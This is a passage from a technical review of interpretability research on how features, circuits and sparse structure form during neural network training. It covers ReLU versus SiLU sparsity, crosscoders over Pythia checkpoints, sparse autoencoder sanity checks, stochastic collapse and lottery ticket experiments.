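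Researchers trained pairs of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, one with ReLU and one with SiLU. As training data increased, the ReLU models became sparser and the SiLU models became denser, each approaching a limit. The ReLU models were sparser at every size and performed about as well on standard tests. Because the pairs were designed to compare activation functions, this is good evidence that this small architectural choice determines whether more training makes a model sparser or denser.

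The limit hardly depended on model size. Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, the share of active neurons rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on nearly 800 billion tokens, had a limit of 6.48%, close to those of the smaller models. Li and colleagues found that larger T5 models are sparser, but the two studies compared models differently. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth similar and estimated the limit for unlimited data, whereas Li and colleagues varied the models' shape and compared them after a fixed amount of training. In the standard T5 family, the MLP is 4 times as wide as its input vectors in the Base model and 64 times as wide in the largest. The two studies agree on depth, since Luo and colleagues also found that deeper, narrower versions of their 0.1-billion-parameter model were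 sparser, up to a point.

### Sparsity in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured activation sparsity in models that companies had already trained and released. Their rule keeps the activations with the largest absolute values until these add up to a chosen share of the total. For activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, whose absolute values total 10, a share of 80% keeps the first two and drops the other three, a sparsity of 60%. They then lowered the share and recorded the "critical sparsity", the highest sparsity at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy on a set of tests.

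| Model | Parameters | Critical sparsity of the MLP neurons | Critical sparsity of the MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 50% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 74% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 66% | 54% |

Critical sparsity generally rose with model size, with exceptions such as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which reached 71%. It also depended on the test and on later training, and the largest Gemma model reached 84% after training to follow instructions. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the individual experts were about as sparse as ordinary MLPs. A diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token, had an average critical sparsity of 68%. A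 Llama model of the same size averaged 52%, though the two sets of tests only partly overlapped.

These models can thus do without half to three-quarters of their neuron activations on a typical token, compared with about 97% in T5-Base, where the removed activations are already zero. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their values as a lower bound, because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more. But critical sparsity measures how much removal a model tolerates, not how many neurons are off. If activations were random numbers from a normal distribution, the 35% smallest in magnitude would make up only 10% of the total magnitude, so dropping them would count as 35% sparsity even though no neuron had specialised. The MLP inputs in the table also give reason for caution, because they have not passed through SiLU, yet the models tolerate losing a good share of them, often more than they tolerate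 losing from the gates.

The results for finished models are also weak evidence about causes. Critical sparsity can't be measured before training, because an untrained model has no accuracy to preserve, so there is no starting value like T5's 50% to compare with. The models in each family differ in more than size. The trend with size may be real, but the more controlled comparison by Luo and colleagues did not find it in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

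### Rarely active neurons and interpretability

Firing on only 5% of tokens does not by itself show that a neuron detects something specific. The weighted sum of a neuron with random incoming weights often follows a roughly normal distribution. If the neuron's bias lowers the mean to 1.645 standard deviations below zero, it fires on about 5% of inputs, and those inputs have in common only that they lie far along a random direction. Li and colleagues found a similar shift in BERT, where the average weighted sum starts near zero and soon becomes negative.

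Their random-data tests support the same conclusion, because neurons fired rarely even in networks trained on random pixels, where there were no objects or textures to detect. A polysemantic neuron can also fire rarely if all the features that share it are rare. A neuron that fired on 5% of the 409,600 positions in the T5 test would still fire about 20,000 times, and those firings could have many unrelated causes.

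Luo and colleagues found that firing rates are distributed similarly in small and large models, and assume that neurons therefore specialise in similar ways. But two models can have the same distribution of rates while their neurons respond to different things. Sparsity may still make neurons easier to interpret. Li and colleagues cite work in which enforcing sparse activations raised the share of neurons that people could interpret.

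## Features tracked across the training of language models

The measurements in the previous section show how often a neuron fires but not what it responds to, so they cannot show when a language model acquires a particular feature. To find out, researchers have to identify the same feature in several checkpoints of one model. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint is not enough, because each autoencoder orders its directions arbitrarily, and direction 500 in one has no connection with direction 500 in the next.

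### One list of features for many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several sets of activations at once and describes them with a single list of features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints. Let $h_t$ be the activation vector that checkpoint $t$ produces for a token. The crosscoder computes

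$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t h_t + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_t = D_t z + c_t .$$

The function $\sigma$ makes most entries of $z$ zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrices $E_t$ and $D_t$, but all checkpoints share $z$, the list of feature strengths. Training minimises

$$\sum_t \|h_t - \hat h_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(z_i \|D_{t,i}\|\big),$$

where $D_{t,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$ and $\Omega$ penalises nonzero values. The length of $D_{t,i}$ is the feature's decoder norm at that checkpoint.

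Suppose a feature has strength 3 on plural nouns. At a late checkpoint, plural nouns shift the activations by 3 units in some direction, so a decoder norm of 1 reconstructs the shift exactly. At an early checkpoint, plural nouns cause no shift, so a norm of 1 would add a wrong vector of length 3 to the reconstruction, resulting in a squared error of 9 as well as the penalty. A norm of 0 avoids both. Training therefore pushes the norm towards zero wherever the feature is absent, and plotting the norm against the training step shows when the feature exists. Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property directly from the activations.

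The strengths come from all the checkpoints together, so a checkpoint can have a nonzero norm for a feature that it does not compute. For example, if a late checkpoint detects plural nouns and an early one detects only a final "s", the early checkpoint's activations still differ on average when the plural feature fires.

### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training, which ended at step 143,000. The crosscoder for the smaller model had 98,304 features, and the main one for the larger model had 32,768.

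Some features were present at step 0, when the weights were still random. These typically responded to specific tokens. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually declined. Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly, and peaked at many different times. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 came after about 2.1 billion tokens, shortly before the jump in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues saw in their models. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so researchers cannot date the onset more precisely.

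Most features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present when its norm was above 0.3, and most were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in only 66%, because 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

Feature directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's directions before and after that step were nearly perpendicular. Directions then rotated more slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from just after the turn. The sharp turn may partly reflect the method, since a feature with almost no length has no meaningful direction, and two random directions in the smaller model's 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The later similarity is harder to explain by chance.

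In the larger model, simple rules identified three kinds of feature. The 230 previous-token features, which respond to the token before the current one, appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The 827 induction features, which help complete repeated pairs of tokens, and the 822 features that depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is consistent with induction heads needing a previous-token head, but step 10,000 corresponds to 21 billion tokens, well after induction heads usually form. One possible reason for the delay is that a general induction head can complete any repeated pair, while a single feature may represent one kind of repetition that the model learns to distinguish later.

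To test whether complex features generally form later, Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, score the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), based on the texts that activated each feature most. The scores had a correlation of 0.309 with the training step at which the features peaked. A correlation this large is unlikely to be chance in a sample of 100 (p = 0.002), but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation, so complexity is a poor guide to when any particular feature will peak.

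### Removing features at each checkpoint

A feature can exist without affecting what the model does, so Ge and colleagues tested the smaller model's features on three tasks, with 1,000 examples each. The first was induction. The second was subject-verb agreement, in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". The third was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

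The researchers estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the task score with respect to that strength, averaging the gradient over several points. They ranked the features by their average effect over all checkpoints, then removed either the top features or all the others. Across the tasks and checkpoints, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping a similar number while removing the rest restored it.

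In the agreement task, features for plural nouns appeared before features that marked the phrase between the subject and the verb, such as "near the desk". Three features related to this phrase were each the largest contributor at different points in training. The features behind an ability can therefore change while the model keeps that ability. The ablations are causal evidence that the model depended on the removed directions at the checkpoints tested, but they don't show what made those directions form.

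### Word statistics before features

The training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few features have formed. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the models' predictions came to closely match the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of consecutive tokens in text. The loss approached the lowest value possible when predicting from those frequencies alone. Biderman and colleagues cite similar findings for models of other sizes and architectures, which first match the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples. Predicting from pairs requires only the identity of the current token, which may be why the models need few new features at this stage.

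Ge and colleagues also measured superposition by adding up the features' capacities. A feature's capacity, as defined for the toy models, is the fraction of a dimension it takes up. The total first fell, then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They suggest that the features present at random initialization were compressed to make room for new ones. On this basis, they divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

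The evidence for the first phase is strong because it comes from the models' predictions and does not depend on the crosscoder. The account of superposition is less certain because the total capacity depends on how many features the crosscoder has. Ge and colleagues think this is why capacity was lower in the larger model.

### Other ways to follow a feature

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time from 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

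Instead of decoder norms, they compared how much removing a feature would affect the task at each checkpoint, which they estimated from gradients. They expressed the three effects as shares that add up to 1:

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

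Early in training, many important features detected particular words or fragments. Features for grammatical classes became important later, and new ones kept appearing after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, early features often worked in only one language, and many later ones worked in several, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. These results support the general order that Ge and colleagues found and extend it to other models. However, human annotators labelled the features, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that labelling is partly subjective and that early features are especially hard to interpret.

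Training one autoencoder on the final checkpoint and applying it to earlier ones takes less compute. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, did this for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. Fewer than 3% of the academic concepts they tracked were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active by the end. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. But this method can't distinguish an absent feature from one whose direction is different at an earlier checkpoint, and Ge and colleagues found that directions keep rotating. The final figure of more than 99% is also unsurprising, because the autoencoder learned its concepts from that checkpoint.

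Researchers can also train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, then match similar directions across checkpoints. Inglis did this with the 70-million-parameter Pythia in a four-week course project in 2024, and also found that simpler features come first. However, a missing match is hard to interpret because even two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint can learn different directions.

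### Measuring attention heads without a list of features

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked specialisation without an autoencoder. The local learning coefficient measures how precisely training has to set the weights. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the current loss. The coefficient is

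$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)} .$$

If the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the values of $w$ with loss within $t$ of the minimum cover a range of width $2\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides this width by $2^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. To measure a single attention head, Wang and colleagues kept all other weights fixed. They could not calculate the volumes exactly, so they estimated $\lambda$ from how much the loss rose when they randomly varied the head's weights near their current values.

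In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the attention heads had similar coefficients early in training, but these later diverged. A clustering algorithm given only the curves of the coefficients over training grouped the heads by function. The groups included previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients had generally memorised more sequences, while heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower coefficients.

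Wang and colleagues then measured the same heads on computer code. They correctly predicted that coefficients would be higher for induction heads, because code often repeats names and phrases, and lower for heads that had memorised sequences uncommon in code. The two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on ordinary training text but different ones on code. Removing the one with the higher coefficient did the most harm on passages with punctuation and special characters. This is good evidence that the two heads had specialised differently, but it does not show that code in the training data caused the difference, because the researchers changed only the text used for measurement.

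The method's estimate assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

### Whether circuits recur

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks, including subject-verb agreement and indirect object identification. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections, up to 5% of the total, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

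Models of different sizes usually learned a task after training on a similar number of tokens. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved at that task. Some heads later lost their roles without any fall in performance. For example, successor heads, which predict the next item in a series (such as Friday after Thursday), weakened while the model could still do the task they supported. In the indirect-object task, the heads involved changed over time, but the overall method stayed the same and was similar in models of different sizes. Larger models generally used more components.

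The evidence on random seeds is more mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite Rivière and Trott (2025), who found that the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses were in different layers in different runs. Other studies they cite found that the overall method can also vary, and that networks with different methods behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The five modular-addition transformers of Nanda and colleagues all used waves, but at different frequencies. A circuit's function is therefore more likely to recur across runs than the particular heads or neurons it uses, though the method can also differ.

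### Neurons that matter only early in training

In image classifiers, neurons that respond mainly to one class of object are left over from early training, and removing them from a trained network often does little harm. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive et al., 2023) traced their origin and examined when the network uses them.

In the early and intermediate layers, class selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs, fell quickly over the next few, and then returned to a level typical of each layer. Removing class-selective neurons from these layers harmed the network much more during the early peak than later in training. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that these neurons help training succeed early on. Ablating only the finished network, where the neurons are unimportant, would have missed this early role.

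### Random networks and random directions

Features found in language models also need to be compared with random baselines. Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores overlapped between trained and random transformers, and that autoencoders often reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. They suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, since each concept is rare, and that a random network preserves much of it. Alternatively, the random network may create or amplify sparse structure. In models of chess games, by contrast, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare in the data, so the sparsity of text may explain part of the result for language models.

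Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They matched each direction in one autoencoder with one in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the weights that detect the direction and those that rebuild it both had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. For one MLP of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 directions per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. For one layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,000 directions, 42% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's directions had no match in any of the others.

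Many unmatched directions still had good descriptions, so they are not necessarily noise. A single autoencoder may find some of a model's interpretable directions and miss others. Training the autoencoders for longer increased the overlap, as did using ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of keeping a fixed number of directions active.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly found the common features, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the rare ones.

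Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and restricted how far the directions could move from their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test changes one fact in the model's output while keeping others the same, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

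Despite these close results, completely random directions do not work equally well. The restricted directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, so a unit vector could still gain a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction during training. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so a learned component of 0.6 can make a large difference. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained by one type of autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Both results are still high for random directions, which seriously weakens these tests as evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

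### What the controls undermine

The random-network control weakens the timeline less than it weakens the study of a single finished model, because the timeline already includes a random network at step 0. The features Ge and colleagues found at step 0 are probably the same kind that Heap and colleagues found in random models. Emergent features have little or no decoder norm at step 0, so the text and architecture alone cannot explain them. Evidence obtained without a crosscoder also points to a change around this time, since agreement accuracy rose and induction heads appeared within the first few billion tokens.

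The details of the timeline are less certain. Another crosscoder might divide the same activations into different features, so neither the number of features nor the history of any single feature can be reliably attributed to the model. If crosscoders also tend to miss rare features, and rare features form late because the model sees few examples of them, the timeline would underestimate how much the model learns late in training. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders or claim that their results apply to them.

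The controls also limit what can be concluded from the ablations. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the tasks, so the model depended on the directions removed. But with 98,304 directions to choose from in only 768 dimensions, a small selection might control a task even if none of them matched a feature the model uses. Repeating the ablations with a crosscoder whose directions are fixed at random values would test whether many more directions must then be removed to disrupt the tasks.

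Evidence that tasks depend on few components also comes from work that does not use autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for circuits among the model's own MLP neurons and found them to be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented individual steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. These neurons' directions do not come from a second trained network, so the seed and random-direction controls do not apply to them. But the study examined models that had finished training, so it does not show when these neurons took on their roles.

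## Pruning experiments and what they show about the parts that training uses

If about 100 neurons are enough to control one behaviour of a language model, the rest of the network may seem unused. Researchers test whether it is by pruning, which means deleting weights, neurons or heads. They have used the results to support three claims that are easy to confuse: that training itself removes parts of a network, that a trained network can lose many parts without performing worse, and that a small part of the network could have learned the task alone. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if two neurons are redundant, a researcher can delete either one without hurting performance, even though training removed neither.

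### How a unit dies

A ReLU neuron is dead when its weighted sum is negative on every training example, and one large step can kill it. Suppose a neuron has one input, which is always positive, an incoming weight of 0.5, a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 2. For an input of 2, its activation is 1 and the output is 2. If the target is 0, the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.02, gradient descent lowers the incoming weight to 0.34 and the bias to −0.08, and the neuron is still active for inputs of 1 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight becomes −1.1 and the bias −0.8, so the activation is 0 for every positive input.

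Dead neurons do not explain T5's sparse activations, because T5 had none.

A dead neuron gets no gradient, so only weight decay changes its weights, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 at every step. If that number is 0.9999, about 37% of a weight is left after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. If the bias shrinks at the same rate, the weighted sum keeps its sign and the neuron stays dead. If biases are exempt from decay, the weighted sum approaches the bias, and a neuron with a positive bias starts firing again. Weight decay also shrinks the weights of active neurons that no longer help to reduce the loss, because little gradient opposes it. This is probably why memorising neurons faded in the arithmetic experiments.

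### Collapse caused by gradient noise

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) argue that the noise in SGD can remove units even without weight decay. If a neuron's weights and bias are all zero and its activation function maps zero to zero, as ReLU does, then all its updates are zero and it stays at zero whatever the data. Similarly, two identical neurons receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

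The noise also gets weaker as the weights approach such a point, which makes it hard to leave. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues describe the distance $\theta$ from the point by

$$d\theta = \mu\theta\,dt + \zeta\theta\,dB,$$

where $\mu$ is the average growth rate, $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise and $dB$ is a small random change. The logarithm of $\theta$ drifts at a rate of $\mu - \zeta^2/2$, so $\theta$ collapses towards zero if $\zeta^2$ is greater than $2\mu$. With $\mu = 0.02$, any $\zeta$ above 0.2 is enough. Since $\mu$ is positive here, the average gradient is pushing the weight away from zero. Noise can therefore remove a unit that would have lowered the loss, as well as the useless weights it removes in diagonal networks.

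They also analysed a two-layer linear network, which learns one mode of the data at a time. Under several simplifying assumptions, a mode of strength $s$ collapses if $s < \eta\kappa^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ the amplitude of the gradient noise. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 2$, the threshold is 0.2, so the network learns a mode of strength 1 but not one of strength 0.1. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.02. The weaker mode can then grow, but its earlier collapse has left it much closer to zero, so it takes longer to appear. If that mode mostly reflects noise in the training data, the delay improves the network's predictions on new data.

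Chen and colleagues found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights in two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted the independent neurons, leaving out those with very small weights and counting near-copies once. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. Training longer at a high rate also left fewer, even after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, and it improved test accuracy once they lowered the rate.

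The experimenters controlled the learning rate, so this is good evidence that it affects how many independent neurons remain. It is weaker evidence that having fewer independent neurons improved accuracy, since the longer phase could have helped in other ways. In the theory, smaller batches should act like higher learning rates, but changing the batch size had complicated effects. The networks used GELU instead of ReLU because ReLU has additional symmetries that the theory does not cover.

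### What a trained network can lose

The usual way to prune a network is to delete the weights with the smallest absolute values. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) cites earlier work that removed more than 90% of a network's weights without reducing its accuracy. This is strong evidence that a much smaller network can do the task, but it does not show that the deleted weights were unused, because researchers typically train the network further after pruning it. For example, a hundred weights of 0.01, each with an input of 1, together add 1 to a neuron's weighted sum. Deleting them all can change the neuron's output considerably, but further training can compensate by raising the neuron's bias by 1.

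In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained a small network to 97.8% accuracy. When they kept only the largest 25% of the weights in its first layer, accuracy fell to 72.5%. When they then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained the pruned network, it reached 96.3%. The original network had relied on the deleted weights, although it could learn the task almost as well without them.

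### The lottery ticket experiment

Sparse networks are usually hard to train from random starting weights, so Frankle and Carbin asked whether the small network left after pruning could have learned the task alone. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete some of the smallest weights, for example 20% of those remaining in each layer.
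4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network, keeping the deleted weights at zero.

They repeated steps 3 to 5 many times. Deleting 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

One of the networks tested was LeNet, a small classifier with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST digits. With 21% of the weights left, the pruned network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full one. With 13.5% left, its accuracy was over 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and with 3.6% left it did about as well as the full network. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results, with accuracy gains of up to 3.5 percentage points.

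In the main control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random weights. At 21% of the original size, the pruned LeNet with its original starting weights learned 2.5 times as fast as this control and was half a percentage point more accurate. Randomly chosen sparse subnetworks also learned more slowly and were less accurate. So both the choice of connections and their starting weights mattered in these small networks. The surviving weights moved further during training than the others, which shows that they did not start close to their trained values.

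Frankle and Carbin proposed that every dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for at most as many steps. They called this the lottery ticket hypothesis, and such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

### Larger networks need some training first

The original procedure did not work on larger networks at their usual learning rates. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) compared pruned networks with the same controls at high levels of sparsity:

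| Network | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Same connections, new random weights | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

In the three larger networks, the original starting weights gave little or no advantage over new random ones. The pruned networks matched the full ones when Frankle and colleagues instead reset the weights to their values from early in training. They used the values from step 500 of 63,000 for ResNet-20, step 1,000 for VGG-16, and about 5% of the way through training for ResNet-50. Networks with randomly chosen connections still did worse when reset to the same steps.

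To see what changed during this early period, the researchers trained two copies of a network from the same weights, with the data in different random orders. They then averaged the two sets of trained weights in different proportions and measured the error of the resulting networks. If the error did not rise, the two runs had reached the same low-error region, so data order no longer affected which region training reached. At these levels of sparsity, pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they passed this test. This correlation held across several networks and training settings, but it does not show why passing the test and matching the full network's accuracy go together.

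Frankle and colleagues do not call these later subnetworks winning tickets, because their weights are no longer random. In the larger networks, the advantage came partly from the first few hundred or thousand training steps, and the experiments don't show that the random initial weights alone determined which connections would work.

### Masks on untrained weights

A mask records which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that the mask alone can preserve much of what a network has learned. They applied masks from trained networks to the starting weights, without training those weights. On MNIST, where chance is 10%, a mask that kept the weights with the largest trained values gave an accuracy of nearly 40%. Keeping only those that also had the same sign before and after training raised this to 80%. Replacing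 every surviving weight with a constant of the same sign gave up to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

In further tests, the researchers gave the surviving weights new random values and retrained the pruned networks. The networks did well only if each weight kept its original sign, so in these small networks the signs seem to be what matters about the starting weights. The researchers also found that setting deleted weights to zero worked better than freezing them at their starting values. This was mainly because many of those weights had been moving towards zero during training, so masking can make some of the same changes that training makes.

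Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, went further and trained only the mask. Each weight has a fixed random value $w$ and an adjustable score $s$, and the network uses the weights with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = -\alpha\, g\, w\, z,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $z$ is the activation that enters the connection, and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the receiving neuron's weighted sum. Backpropagation supplies $g$. In ordinary training, the weight itself would change by $-\alpha g z$.

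Suppose $g = -2$, so the loss falls if the weighted sum rises, and let $z = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Ordinary training would raise the weight by 0.2, whatever its value. The mask method would instead raise the score of a weight of 0.5 by 0.1 and lower the score of a weight of −0.5 by the same amount. This is still a form of credit assignment because it identifies which connections contributed to the error, but the method can only keep or drop each connection.

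With this method, Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork of a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) showed that a randomly weighted transformer could translate text once some of its weights were masked. With fixed, pretrained word vectors, the masked transformers reached 98% and 92% of trained transformers' scores on two translation tests.

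Such subnetworks exist because a large network has so many possible masks. There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 of 100 weights. If a task needs a weight of 0.5 and four parallel connections have weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, dropping the third leaves weights that sum to 0.5. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites a proof that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given target network. But the proof shows only that a good mask exists, and ordinary gradient descent may never find it. A search that finds it has used the training data to choose among the possible masks.

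### The lottery ticket conjecture

Frankle and Carbin also made a stronger conjecture, that SGD finds and trains a subset of weights that happen to have good starting values. They called this untested. It would help explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a larger network contains more subnetworks and so is more likely to contain one with good starting values.

The pruning results do not establish the conjecture, because researchers identify the winning ticket only after training the full network. A subnetwork that can learn alone may not be the part that learned in the full network, where the other weights also affected its gradients. Testing the conjecture requires predicting from the starting weights which parts training will use.

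Bebchuk and Shavit came close to such a test in their toy networks, which learn logical rules. Each rule contains several groups of four inputs, and the answer is "true" if all four inputs in any group are on. A neuron can detect a group by giving all four inputs positive weights, and neurons that count against the answer use another simple pattern of signs. Researchers can therefore check how close each neuron was to each pattern before training.

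In a fully connected network with 32 hidden neurons, 59% of the patterns present at the end of training had started with at most one of the four signs wrong, compared with 39% of all combinations of neuron and group. Patterns that started nearly correct were thus more likely to form, but the other 41% of final patterns had started with at least two signs wrong. Some nearly correct patterns were lost during training, mostly on neurons that were already close to the patterns for several other groups, so whether a good start succeeded depended on competition with other features for the same neuron.

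Pruned networks with the same number of first-layer weights gave similar results:

| Mask | Accuracy | Final patterns that started with at most one wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6% | 55% |
| From a trained network, reset to the start | 76.7% | 69% |

The full network, with twice as many first-layer weights, reached 77.1% accuracy. The pruned networks often recovered the same pattern on a different neuron, so the winning ticket preserved a set of compatible features rather than a fixed set of neurons. These results support a weaker version of the conjecture, in which the starting weights make some outcomes more likely and training determines which one occurs. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their conclusions to small networks that compute logical formulas.

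Other recent work also leaves the conjecture open. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that many studies have found networks in which some hidden units learn the data while others contribute little, and it uses a simple model to investigate whether this is related to winning tickets. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that researchers can select the winning directions of a sparse autoencoder after 5% of its training. It does not claim that the outcome is fully settled by then, and the selection is made after training has begun, not from the starting weights.

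### Skills that need broader training

The lottery ticket experiments trained the full and pruned networks on the same data. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether a network can learn a single skill from examples of that skill alone. They used parity tasks, in which the network must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple skills each involved four positions, and one composite skill involved all 16.

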